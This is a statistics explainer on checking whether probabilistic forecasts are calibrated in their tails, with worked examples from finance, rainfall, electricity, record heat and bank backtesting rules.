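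Tails can also be too light because the stated standard deviation is too large. If 1,000 residuals have a standard deviation of 1 except for one erroneous value of 20, the estimated standard deviation rises to 1.18. Ordinary outcomes then exceed the 99.9% quantile about once in 7,800 cases instead of once in 1,000. Similarly, if a cautious forecaster deliberately adds 25% to a correct standard deviation, the 50% interval contains 60% of outcomes, and outcomes exceed the 99.9% quantile about once in 18,000 cases. The z-scores are still normal, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so dividing the stated standard deviations by 1.25 corrects the quantiles at every level.

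When the outliers are real, the forecast can be too wide in the middle and much too thin in the tail. Filipović and Pasricha (2022), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression*, predicted the monthly returns of US stocks from 1987 to 2016 and standardised the errors using the model's own uncertainty. The model predicted that 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but 84.8% did. The share within two standard deviations was 96.6%, close to the Gaussian 95.4%. But 0.623% of errors were more than four standard deviations from zero, about 100 times the Gaussian share. Shrinking the standard deviation by about 30% would correct the share within one standard deviation but understate the tail even more.

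### One-sided tails

When an outcome has a floor or ceiling near the forecast, large errors can occur on only one side. Daily rainfall, for example, cannot be negative. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm, its standard deviation is also 2 mm. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives negative rainfall a 16% probability and badly understates the probability of heavy rain.

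Delays and failures have a similar effect without any strict limit. A train can easily arrive an hour late but hardly ever an hour early, and a broken generator can only reduce supply. One way to model this is to add a one-sided random shift to a normal error. If the shift follows a half-normal distribution, the sum follows a skew-normal distribution. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global--local shrinkage priors* (2026) combines this shift with a gamma-distributed w, as in the derivation of the Student's t, to produce errors that are both skewed and heavy-tailed.

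Symmetric errors in an input become skewed when the outcome depends on it nonlinearly. Wind power, for example, grows as the cube of wind speed. Take a forecast of 10 metres per second whose error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Wind 3 metres per second faster than forecast produces 1,197 more units of power, while wind 3 metres per second slower produces only 657 fewer.

Analysts often fit a model to the logarithm of a cost or a concentration because the errors are closer to normal on that scale. Back-transforming the forecast gives a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Replacing it with a Gaussian of the same mean and standard deviation ignores this skew. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, that Gaussian gives negative values a 3% probability. Exponentiating the predicted logarithm gives the median, which in this example is 12% below the mean,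 so using it as the mean makes the forecast too low on average.

A second regime that the model does not represent can also make errors lopsided. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are usually centred on 0, but in 5% of cases, perhaps during a strike or an equipment fault, they are centred on 3 with the same standard deviation. *DeRegiME* (2026) describes a forecasting model for such situations, in which each regime has its own offset and spread. It also distinguishes a mixture of Gaussians from a single Gaussian whose variance is a weighted average over the regimes. The single Gaussian can widen when the unusual regime is likely, but it stays symmetric.

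The table shows how often outcomes in each example fall beyond the quantiles of a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation. The delay example adds an exponential delay with a mean of 1 to a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cause | Skewness | Above the 95% quantile (stated 5%) | Above the 99.9% quantile (stated 0.1%) | Below the 0.1% quantile (stated 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
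| Floor at zero | 2.00 | 7.1% | 1.7% | Never |
| One-sided delays | 0.71 | 5.9% | 0.77% | 0.008% |
| Cube of wind speed | 0.60 | 6.3% | 0.54% | Practically never |
| Back-transformed logarithm | 1.75 | 6.6% | 1.4% | Never |
| Second regime | 0.68 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Skewness alone does not identify the cause. The delays and the second regime have almost the same skewness, but the second regime produces more extreme exceedances, nearly all of them from the 5% of unusual cases. If those cases share a recognisable circumstance, a second regime is the likely explanation. For the wind and logarithm examples, the useful check is to repeat the analysis on the original scale, where the errors should be symmetric. A floor most affects predictions close to it, so the skewness should decrease as the predicted value rises.

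Chatbot answer lengths can combine several of these causes. Besanson capped answers at roughly 4,000 tokens and used a straight line to predict each answer's length from the length of the preceding text. The resulting Gaussian limits on length were too high at the 60% level and too low at 95% and 98%. The same kind of limit came within half a percentage point of the stated coverage at every level in a simulated workload with normal errors, so the method itself was sound. The real residuals had a skewness of 0.78 but an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of only 0.22.

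An answer cannot have a negative length, which helps explain the skewness. The low kurtosis is more surprising, because a skew-normal distribution with the same skewness has an excess kurtosis of 0.63, and a gamma distribution has 0.91. A length limit, either the cap or one from the chatbot itself, could explain the difference by stopping long answers before they become extreme. The errors also varied with the type of conversation. A prediction limit designed to cover 90% of answers in short conversations covered 98.8% in long ones, so the pooled residuals probably mix at least two regimes.

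*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), however, collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found clearly heavy-tailed lengths. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the lengths of repeated answers to one prompt are consistent with heavy tails. Variation in the chance of stopping could explain this. If a chatbot had the same small chance of stopping after every token, lengths would have an exponential tail. If that chance varies from response to response according to a gamma distribution, the lengths across all responses have a power-law tail, by nearly the same integral that produces the Student's t. Besanson's small excess kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that very long answers are rare in a system without a cap.

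### Telling a variance fault from a shape fault

An analyst can test whether a heavy tail comes from the variance by modeling the standard deviation separately for each case and recomputing the z-scores. If they become normal, the variance was the problem, and the analyst can keep the Gaussian shape. In the example with variances of 0.36 and 1.64, dividing each residual by its own standard deviation, 0.6 or 1.28, gives an exactly normal distribution. If the z-scores remain heavy-tailed or skewed, either the shape is wrong or the new variances are still inaccurate.

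*Large-Scale Estimation under Unknown Heteroskedasticity* (2025) reports this check on data for students grouped by teacher. It divides each student's deviation from the teacher's average by a standard deviation calculated from that teacher's other students. Because each standard deviation is estimated from a limited number of students, normal errors would give z-scores that follow a mixture of Student's t distributions rather than a normal distribution, with degrees of freedom that depend on the number of students. Two tests found no significant departure from that mixture (p = 0.34 and 0.22), and the tails differed only minimally. An analyst who had compared the same z-scores with a normal curve could have mistaken the effect of estimating the standard deviations for heavy tails in the errors.

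Stock returns usually have both heavy and one-sided tails. Lawford fitted a GARCH model, which updates the variance each day from the previous day's variance and squared error, to 1,255 daily S&P 500 returns from June 2021 to June 2026. The excess kurtosis fell from 6.54 to 1.56, so changing variance explained most of it. A skewness of −0.49 remained. Changing variance alone cannot produce skewness if the predicted mean is right each day, because it only mixes symmetric curves with the same centre.

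The far tail also improved much less than the kurtosis. After rescaling by the median and the interquartile range, the lowest 0.1% of raw returns lay below −4.82, against −3.24 for a fitted Gaussian. After the GARCH correction the figures were −4.70 and −3.12, so the gap stayed at 1.58. With 1,255 days, these empirical quantiles depend on one or two observations, but *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) finds the same general pattern in much longer records. Returns in those records were still heavy-tailed after a GARCH correction, though less so, and losses had heavier tails than gains.

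*Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) divided the return on Japanese shares in each session by the volatility measured from price movements within that session, and the kurtosis fell from very high values to near 3. This suggests that returns are close to normal once the actual volatility is known. However, dividing this way also tends to shrink outliers, because a sudden price jump increases both the return and the measured volatility. The measured volatility is also available only after the session ends, whereas a GARCH forecast uses only earlier data. A forecaster who has to predict the volatility still faces a scale mixture and needs a predictive distribution with heavier tails.

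The kurtosis formula can show whether a suspected source of variation is large enough to explain heavy tails. In Filipović and Pasricha's forecasts, the variance of the standardised errors averaged 0.98 across months, and this monthly figure itself had a variance of 0.42. If the errors within each month were normal, this variation would give a kurtosis of about 4.3. A mixture with that kurtosis would typically put 72 or 73% of errors within one standard deviation, well short of the 84.8% that Filipović and Pasricha observed. Differences between months are therefore only part of the explanation, and the rest must come from differences between stocks in the same month or from the shape of the errors. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* reports a similar pattern in machine-learning models of materials and chemical properties, where errors often stay heavy-tailed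 after division by the stated uncertainties.

Sometimes no analysis of the residuals can separate the two faults. If σ² is drawn independently for each case from an inverse-gamma distribution, and nothing available beforehand predicts it, the outcomes have exactly the same distribution as independent draws from a Student's t. A forecaster should then issue the Student's t, even though the errors are normal given σ. A new input that predicts σ would allow a narrower forecast on quiet days and a wider one on noisy days.

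## Checking the tails with plots and ratios

An analyst should check a forecast's tails on cases that were not used to fit the model. On the training data, the z-scores have roughly the right spread almost automatically, because fitting sets the standard deviation to match those same residuals. When forecasts form a time series, the held-out cases should come after the training period, as they would in real use. The analyst records each outcome with its full predictive distribution and computes a z-score and a PIT value from them.

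### Quantile plots and PIT histograms

A quantile-quantile plot is a good first check. The analyst sorts the n z-scores and plots the i-th smallest against the normal quantile for probability (i − 0.5)/n. Correct Gaussian forecasts give points close to the diagonal. Points along a steeper straight line mean the stated standard deviations are too small by a common factor, and points along a parallel line mean a constant bias. A curve means the shape is wrong, or the standard deviation is wrong by different amounts in different cases.

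A heavy upper tail shows up as points above the diagonal at the upper end, and a heavy lower tail as points below it at the lower end. Z-scores from a Student's t distribution therefore bend away from the diagonal in opposite directions at the two ends, while Gumbel z-scores lie above it at both, because their upper tail is heavy and their lower tail is light. With 1,000 z-scores, the top point sits at a normal quantile of 3.29, and its height would typically be about 5.3 if the z-scores came from a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1. But the largest of 1,000 exactly normal z-scores falls outside the range from 2.75 to 3.88 one time in ten, so a bend that starts well before the last few points is much better evidence than one stray point.

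The PIT histogram works for any predictive distribution, but it can be misleading about the tails. If 1,000 outcomes follow the same Student's t and the forecasts are Gaussian, a histogram with ten bins will have about 122 values in each of the two middle bins and 80 in each of the outer ones. An analyst would conclude that the forecasts are slightly too wide. But outcomes high enough to have a forecast probability of 1 in 1,000 occur five times as often as forecast. The histogram doesn't show this because the top bin starts at only 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and within that bin the shortage of moderately high outcomes outweighs the surplus of very high ones.

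### Flat histograms from bad forecasts

Even a perfectly flat histogram does not show that the forecasts are good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean, μ, that varied from case to case, also with a standard deviation of 1. They compared four forecasters:

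- The ideal forecaster knows μ each time and issues the correct curve.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, a normal curve with variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster is the coin-tosser from earlier, who blends the correct curve with a copy shifted one unit up or down.
- The fourth, based on an example by Hamill, passes each case at random to one of three students. One forecasts half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one uses a standard deviation of 1.3.

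All four PIT histograms were essentially flat.

For the unfocused forecaster, the cancellation is exact. Measured from the true mean, the 99% quantile of the forecast is 3.08 when the shift is upward and 2.08 when it is downward. Outcomes exceed 3.08 0.1% of the time and 2.08 1.9% of the time, which averages to 1%. The cancellation holds at every level because the two quantiles are always one unit apart, at x and x − 1. Each forecast puts probability ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] below its own quantile, which is also the average share of outcomes that fall below the two quantiles.

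Counting how often outcomes pass the forecast's own quantiles therefore cannot detect this fault, however extreme the quantile, but comparing how often they pass a fixed value with the forecast probability can. In the simulation's setup, 1% of outcomes exceed 3.29, but the unfocused forecasts put the average probability at 1.85%. For the value that 0.1% of outcomes exceed, they put it at 0.27%.

The errors of Hamill's student forecasters cancel only approximately. The share of outcomes below any forecast quantile is within 0.32 percentage points of the stated share, a gap too small to see in a histogram. At the 99.9% quantile the gap is only 0.07 points, but outcomes exceed that quantile about 0.17% of the time instead of the stated 0.1%, or 1.7 times as often.

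### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues base their definition of tail calibration on whether outcomes exceed a high threshold t as often as the forecasts imply and, when they do, whether they exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply.

The occurrence ratio answers the first question:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

The sum runs over all cases, including those where the outcome stayed below t. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts understated the risk.

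The conditional PIT answers the second. For each outcome y above t, it is

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For each outcome y above a threshold t, we can compute the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no higher than y. If the forecast distribution of sizes above t is right, these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. They measure each exceedance relative to its own forecast's scale, which matters at high thresholds. As t rises, the chance that an outcome already above t exceeds it by at least a fixed amount tends to 1 for every power-law tail and to 0 for every tail lighter than exponential, so comparing those raw chances could make two very different tails look alike.

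A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the distribution of the conditional PIT values approaches uniform. Data can never reach that limit. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* uses a variant in which both conditions hold at one chosen threshold.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the "extremist" beat a perfect forecaster because the evaluation looked only at high outcomes. The conditional PIT avoids this problem by comparing high outcomes only with the part of the forecast above t. If outcomes follow F, those above t follow that part of F, so a perfect forecaster gets uniform values. The occurrence ratio avoids the problem by counting false alarms, since a forecaster who exaggerates every risk gets a large denominator.

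Allen and colleagues also combine the two checks in one curve. For each u between 0 and 1,

R(u) = (number of conditional PIT values at or below u) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

Under tail calibration the curve follows the diagonal. Its height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio.

Neither check is enough alone. Suppose a fixed forecast gives every range of values above t half its true probability. The conditional PIT values are uniform, but exceedances occur twice as often as forecast. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster with the opposite failure. Each outcome is exponential, with a rate drawn from a gamma distribution, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn independently from the same gamma distribution. The average forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is then correct. But the highest outcomes come mostly from cases with a low rate, which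 the forecaster doesn't recognise, so they overshoot the threshold by far more than forecast. If the rates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 23% of conditional PIT values fall below one half at the threshold that 1% of outcomes exceed, and that share goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Ordinary calibration does not imply tail calibration either. In another example, outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides whether the forecast is uniform from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The PIT values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for the first forecast and between 0 and 0.5 for the second, so the overall histogram is flat. Yet 10% of outcomes exceed 0.9, while the forecasts give this a chance of 5% or 55%, which averages 30%, so the occurrence ratio is one third. When the forecast runs from 0 to 2, the conditional PIT values for outcomes above 0.9 cannot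 exceed about 0.09. Real forecasts of UK wind speeds show a similar gap between overall and tail calibration.

A forecaster can also be tail calibrated without having a flat PIT histogram. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* describes a forecaster who issues the correct normal curve above the mean but doubles the standard deviation below it. This forecaster is perfectly tail calibrated at any threshold above all the means, but the PIT histogram is far from flat, with only 0.5% of values in the lowest tenth and 19% between 0.4 and 0.5.

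### A check by hand

Suppose an electricity operator has 500 held-out daily forecasts, each normal with one of three means and a standard deviation of 50 MW. The operator chooses a threshold of 1,100 MW.

| Forecast mean | Days | Forecast chance of exceeding 1,100 MW | Expected exceedances | Outcomes above 1,100 MW (conditional PIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | 330 | 0.135% | 0.45 | 1,125 (0.83) |
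| 1,000 MW | 150 | 2.28% | 3.41 | 1,104 (0.18), 1,112 (0.45), 1,128 (0.77), 1,146 (0.92), 1,171 (0.99) |
| 1,050 MW | 20 | 15.9% | 3.17 | 1,108 (0.22), 1,121 (0.51), 1,140 (0.77), 1,163 (0.92) |
| All | 500 | | 7.03 | 10 exceedances |

The occurrence ratio is 10/7.03 = 1.42. For the outcome of 1,128 MW, the forecast has F(1,128) = 0.9948 and F(1,100) = 0.9772, so the conditional PIT is (0.9948 − 0.9772)/(1 − 0.9772) = 0.77. We then get the combined curve by counting.

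| u | Conditional PIT values at or below u | Expected number | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5.27 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 7.03 | 1.42 |

The rise of the curve between two values of u shows how the observed number of exceedances in that range compares with the expected number. Up to 0.75 there are 4 exceedances against an expected 5.3, and above 0.75 there are 6 against an expected 1.8. The forecasts give enough probability to small exceedances and far too little to large ones, as a Gaussian would if the true tail were heavy. But ten exceedances are weak evidence, because a correct forecast with 7 expected exceedances produces 10 or more about one time in six. The operator therefore needs a significance test before changing the model.

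Different faults give different patterns.

| Occurrence ratio | Conditional PIT values | Combined curve | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Uniform | Straight line, steeper than the diagonal | Exceedances too frequent, but of the forecast sizes |
| Near 1 | Mostly high | Sags below the diagonal, then returns to it | Right frequency, but exceedances larger than forecast |
| Above 1 | Mostly high | Ends above the diagonal with a steep final rise | Tail too light, or standard deviation too small |
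| Below 1 | Mostly low | Flattens and ends below the diagonal | Tail too heavy, or standard deviation too large |
| Near 1 | Piled up at both ends | Rises steeply at each end | Sizes overstated in some cases and understated in others |

The Student's t example, which looked too wide in the PIT histogram, fits the third row. At the Gaussian's 99% quantile, the occurrence ratio is 1.5. About 35% of the outcomes above that quantile also exceed the 99.9% quantile, so their conditional PIT values lie in the top tenth. The fourth row describes another forecaster studied by Allen and colleagues. This forecaster knows the rate of each exponential outcome but stretches every forecast by 40%, so about 62% of the conditional PIT values fall below one half at every threshold.

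When exceedances are both too frequent and too large, the two errors push the middle of the combined curve in opposite directions. In the operator's data the curve is at 0.43 when u = 0.5, close to the diagonal, although the typical exceedance is much larger than forecast. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* proposes multiplying the occurrence ratio by the u-quantile of the conditional PIT values instead. Both errors then push the curve up, and it reaches 1.10 at u = 0.5. The average distance between this curve and the diagonal summarizes tail miscalibration in one number, which is 0.38 for the operator. Allen and colleagues use the largest distance between their own curve and the diagonal, here 0.42.

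### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold focuses the check on more extreme outcomes but leaves fewer exceedances, so it helps to plot the occurrence ratio over a range of thresholds. In the Student's t example, the ratio rises from about 1 at the Gaussian's 97.5% quantile to 5.2 at its 99.9% quantile. If the ratio is still rising at the highest threshold with enough data, the forecast may be even worse calibrated beyond it. The analyst should choose the thresholds based on older records or the decision at stake, before seeing which ones make the forecast look good.

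A fixed threshold such as 1,100 MW matches how people experience extremes, but a few days with high predicted means can dominate the count, as with the earlier heatwave forecasts. In the operator's data, 20 of the 500 days account for 45% of the expected exceedances.

The threshold can instead be each forecast's own quantile at some level p. The expected number of exceedances is then n(1 − p), and the conditional PIT simplifies to (PIT − p)/(1 − p), so the check magnifies the top of the PIT histogram. It tests the far tail of every forecast equally. But the unfocused forecaster passes this check at every level p and fails the fixed-threshold check, so it makes sense to run both.

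Thresholds can also vary with place and season. A rainfall total that is routine on a mountain may flood a city, so a single threshold for both would mainly test the mountain forecasts.

### The lower tail and other ranges

The same checks apply to low outcomes. With a low threshold s, the occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes below s divided by ΣFᵢ(s), and the conditional PIT for those outcomes is F(y)/F(s). The most extreme outcomes here have values near 0, so too many values near 0 mean that the lower tail is too light.

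*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) extends the definition to any interval from a to b. The conditional PIT becomes (F(y) − F(a))/(F(b) − F(a)), and the average forecast probability of the interval has to match how often outcomes fall in it. The paper applies this to day-ahead electricity prices in Germany, which sometimes fall below zero when supply exceeds demand. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. A neural network issued a four-parameter distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed, for every hour of 2019 and 2020.

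The model used a more flexible distribution than the Gaussian. Its PIT values were practically uniform over all prices, and its forecast frequency of negative prices was within about 6% of the observed frequency. But it exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall, whereas a Gaussian might have understated it. As a result, the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed shares at ten levels was 0.061 for negative prices, compared with 0.0009 for all prices.

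### Checking within groups

A forecast can pass every check so far and still be wrong on days identifiable in advance. Allen and colleagues give an example in which outcomes are exponential with a mean of 1. A coin toss shifts the forecast up by 0.41, which multiplies its tail probabilities by 1.5, or down by 0.69, which halves them. The average tail probability is exactly right, and so is the predicted distribution of the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold, because an exponential distribution has the same shape above any threshold. Sorting the cases by predicted mean reveals the error, because the occurrence ratio is 2/3 for the high forecasts and 2 for the low ones.

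The climatological forecaster issues the same forecast every time, so the analyst has to sort by an input instead of by predicted value. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster's occurrence ratio at the threshold that 1% of outcomes exceed is 1 overall, but 1.99 when μ is positive and 0.01 when μ is negative. Allen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a million simulated exponential outcomes, which they divided into three groups by rate. The ideal forecaster's combined curve stayed on the diagonal in all three groups, while the climatological forecaster's was clearly off it.

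Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. An insurer that charges everyone the same annual premium may need only the overall frequency, but a grid operator who decides each evening how much reserve to buy needs the right probability for that night.

Groups should depend only on what was known when the model issued the forecast, such as the season, the location, the predicted mean or the stated standard deviation. Each group also needs enough expected exceedances. In the operator's data, the occurrence ratios for the three predicted means are 2.2, 1.5 and 1.3. The ratio is highest where the threshold is farthest into the tail, which is consistent with a predicted tail that is too light, but the 2.2 comes from a single exceedance.

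### Rainfall in central Europe

The earlier comparison of logistic and generalised extreme value rain forecasts comes from the main case study by Allen and colleagues, which covers 81,548 forecasts from 2017 and 2018. Its thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements.

The comparison covered four versions of the forecast. The first was the raw ensemble of 51 runs from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The second replaced the runs with a logistic distribution whose location and scale were the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The other two corrected the ensemble statistically using 20 years of past forecasts, one producing a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution. All three distributions moved any probability of negative rainfall to exactly zero rainfall.

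An ensemble's distribution function jumps at each run, so the analyst draws a random PIT value within the jump to avoid artificial clusters. When all 51 runs stay below a threshold, the forecast probability of exceeding it is zero, which is almost certainly too low for heavy rain.

The raw ensemble was too narrow and tended to forecast too much rain overall, and its tail calibration worsened as the threshold rose. Smoothing it into a logistic distribution improved tail calibration but seemed to worsen overall calibration, so a user's choice between the two would depend on which check they ran. Of the four versions, only the generalised extreme value forecasts did well on both checks.

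Even those were not perfect when Allen and colleagues tested frequency and size separately. The sizes differed detectably from the forecasts at 5 mm (p = 0.00) and 10 mm (p = 0.01), though not at 15 mm (p = 0.83). The amount of data probably explains part of this difference. If the earlier percentiles still held, about 2,400 outcomes would exceed 5 mm, enough to reveal a small error, compared with about 400 above 15 mm. The other three versions failed both tests at 10 and 15 mm, with p-values of practically zero. These tests treat all cases as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations at once.

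### Record heat and AI weather models

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used the same checks to compare two AI weather models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They tested the ensemble both raw and after a statistical correction that produces a normal distribution. The forecasts cover temperatures over all land in 2022. Each threshold is a quantile of the temperatures from 1979 to 2017 for that grid cell, month and hour, and the highest threshold is the record for those years. The table gives occurrence ratios for forecasts three days ahead.

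| Forecast | 90th percentile | Records |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 | Close to 1 | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Physics-based ensemble, raw | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble, Gaussian correction | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Both AI models also forecast the sizes well. The cumulative share of their conditional PIT values was never more than 0.02 from the diagonal.

After the Gaussian correction, forecasts that had understated record heat overstated it, implying about 39% more records than occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal curve's tail is too heavy for record temperatures. This is plausible because the corrected forecasts had about the right spread on average. But an occurrence ratio cannot distinguish a heavy tail from a standard deviation that is too large on hot days, and the ratio was already below 1 at the 90th percentile. Either way, replacing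 the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution would probably make these forecasts worse.

Another popular check, counting how many record-high temperatures were hotter than every ensemble member, would not have revealed the problem. It uses only days when a record was broken, so any forecast that exaggerates the chance of extremes scores well. Across lead times, 39 to 45% of records were hotter than every run of the raw ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 9 to 16% for 51 random draws from the Gaussian forecasts. The Gaussian forecasts therefore look as good on this check as WeatherNext2, the best AI model.

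The figures also depend on the time of day. All forecasts started at midnight Universal Time, so the three-day forecasts are also for midnight, when it is night over most of the world's land. The raw ensemble was much better calibrated by day, so its ratio of 1.48 applies mainly to unusually warm nights.

The largest uncertainty may be in the observations. Wessel and colleagues treated the starting state of the European Centre's high-resolution forecast as the truth, and it contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appear in both. Switching to ERA5 would by itself lower every forecast's occurrence ratio for records by roughly a fifth, which would make WeatherNext2 look underconfident and the raw ensemble much less overconfident.

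## Testing whether a tail failure is more than chance

A significance test shows whether a result such as the electricity operator's 10 exceedances, against 7 expected, could easily have happened by chance. The analyst calculates the probability that a correct forecast would give a result at least as bad as the observed one, and rejects the forecast if that probability is below a threshold, usually 5%.

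For any set of independent forecasts, simulation can estimate the chance of at least 10 exceedances when the predictive distributions are correct. The analyst draws one outcome for each case from its own predictive distribution, counts the exceedances, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The estimate is the share of repetitions with at least 10 exceedances.

### Counting exceedances

The calculation is simpler when the threshold is each forecast's own quantile. If the forecasts are correct and the cases independent, every case has the same chance p of an exceedance, and the number of exceedances in n cases follows a binomial distribution. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test for this situation. It compares the probability of the observed count x at the stated rate p with its probability at the observed rate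 p̂ = x/n:

LR = 2 [x ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal. For a correct forecast it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 rejects the forecast at the 5% level. With 250 forecasts and the 99% quantile, the expected number of exceedances is 2.5. The statistic is 0.77 for four exceedances, 1.96 for five, 3.56 for six and 5.50 for seven, so the test rejects at seven.

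*A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) treats the statistic as undefined when there are no exceedances, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. Under the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 is 0, the statistic is 5.03 and the test rejects the forecast as too cautious, although a correct forecast has no exceedances in 8% of such samples. An analyst concerned only about understated risk can avoid this problem by using the binomial probability of x or more exceedances.

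That exact probability is also safer than the common shortcut of dividing the excess count by its standard deviation and using a normal table. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) points out that the count's distribution does not approach a normal distribution as n grows if the expected number of exceedances stays small. For example, 250 forecasts should produce an average of 0.25 exceedances of the 99.9% quantile. Two exceedances are 3.5 standard deviations above that average, so the shortcut gives a probability of about 1 in 4,300, while the true chance of two or more is 1 in 38.

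### The bank-supervision zones

Bank supervisors use a count like this to decide whether a bank can rely on its own risk model. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, a bank compares each day's trading loss with its model's 99% quantile for that loss, which banks call the value-at-risk. The number of exceedances in the past 250 trading days determines whether the model is in the green, amber or red zone and sets a multiplier for the capital requirement. The bank counts exceedances once with actual losses and once with the losses it would have had if its positions had not changed during the day, and uses the higher count. A day with missing figures counts as an exceedance.

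The last two columns of the table give the chance of each zone for a correct model and for a Gaussian model that has the right variance when losses follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Correct model | Gaussian model, Student's t losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 67.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 31.7% |
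| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The Student's t column follows from the true exceedance rate of 1.5%, which gives an expected count of 250 × 0.015 = 3.75 and a 32% binomial probability of five or more. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, got 32.4% in 10,000 simulations. So the faulty model leaves the green zone in about one year in three, compared with one in nine for a correct model.

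The zones exist because no single cutoff reliably separates correct models from inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reports that a cutoff that rejects models at five or more exceedances would pass a model with a true exceedance rate of 2% in 43.9% of years, and one with a rate of 3% in 12.8%. Raising the cutoff to seven would reduce rejections of correct models from 10.8% to 1.4%, but it would pass the 3% model in 37.5% of years.

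The Basel Committee also explains how it sized the first penalty. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the supposed 99% quantile is really a 98% quantile. Under a normal curve, the 99% quantile is about 13% larger than the 98% quantile, so the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that fat tails may require a larger increase. Under the Student's t above, the 99% quantile is 22% larger than the 98% quantile.

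Individual trading desks face a much looser limit. A desk loses permission to use its own model if its losses exceed the 99% quantile more than 12 times, or the 97.5% quantile more than 30 times, in 12 months. If its losses were independent and followed the Student's t, a desk with a Gaussian model would break the 99% limit about once in 8,000 years. Even a desk whose true exceedance rate was 5% would stay within that limit in 52% of years. The rule can identify badly wrong models, but passing it is almost no evidence about the shape of the tail.

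### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a forecast that is wrong in a specified way. Campbell cites Kupiec's result that one year of daily data gives a 65% chance of detecting an exceedance rate of 3% when the stated rate is 1%, and two years give roughly 90%. (Campbell gives the one-year cutoff as eight exceedances, but a cutoff of seven reproduces the 65%.) Heavy tails produce a much smaller error than this threefold one at the 99% quantile.

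The best quantile to count at depends on the fault. The table gives the number of independent forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting each of two faults, using a test that rejects correct forecasts at most about 5% of the time. In the first, the outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the stated variance. In the second, they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation 10% larger than stated.

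| Quantile | Stated rate | True rate, Student's t | Forecasts needed | True rate, larger standard deviation | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.63% | 97,000 | 3.74% | 1,200 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.50% | 3,000 | 1.72% | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.52% | 820 | 0.25% | 4,600 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.24% | 1,200 | 0.036% | 19,000 |

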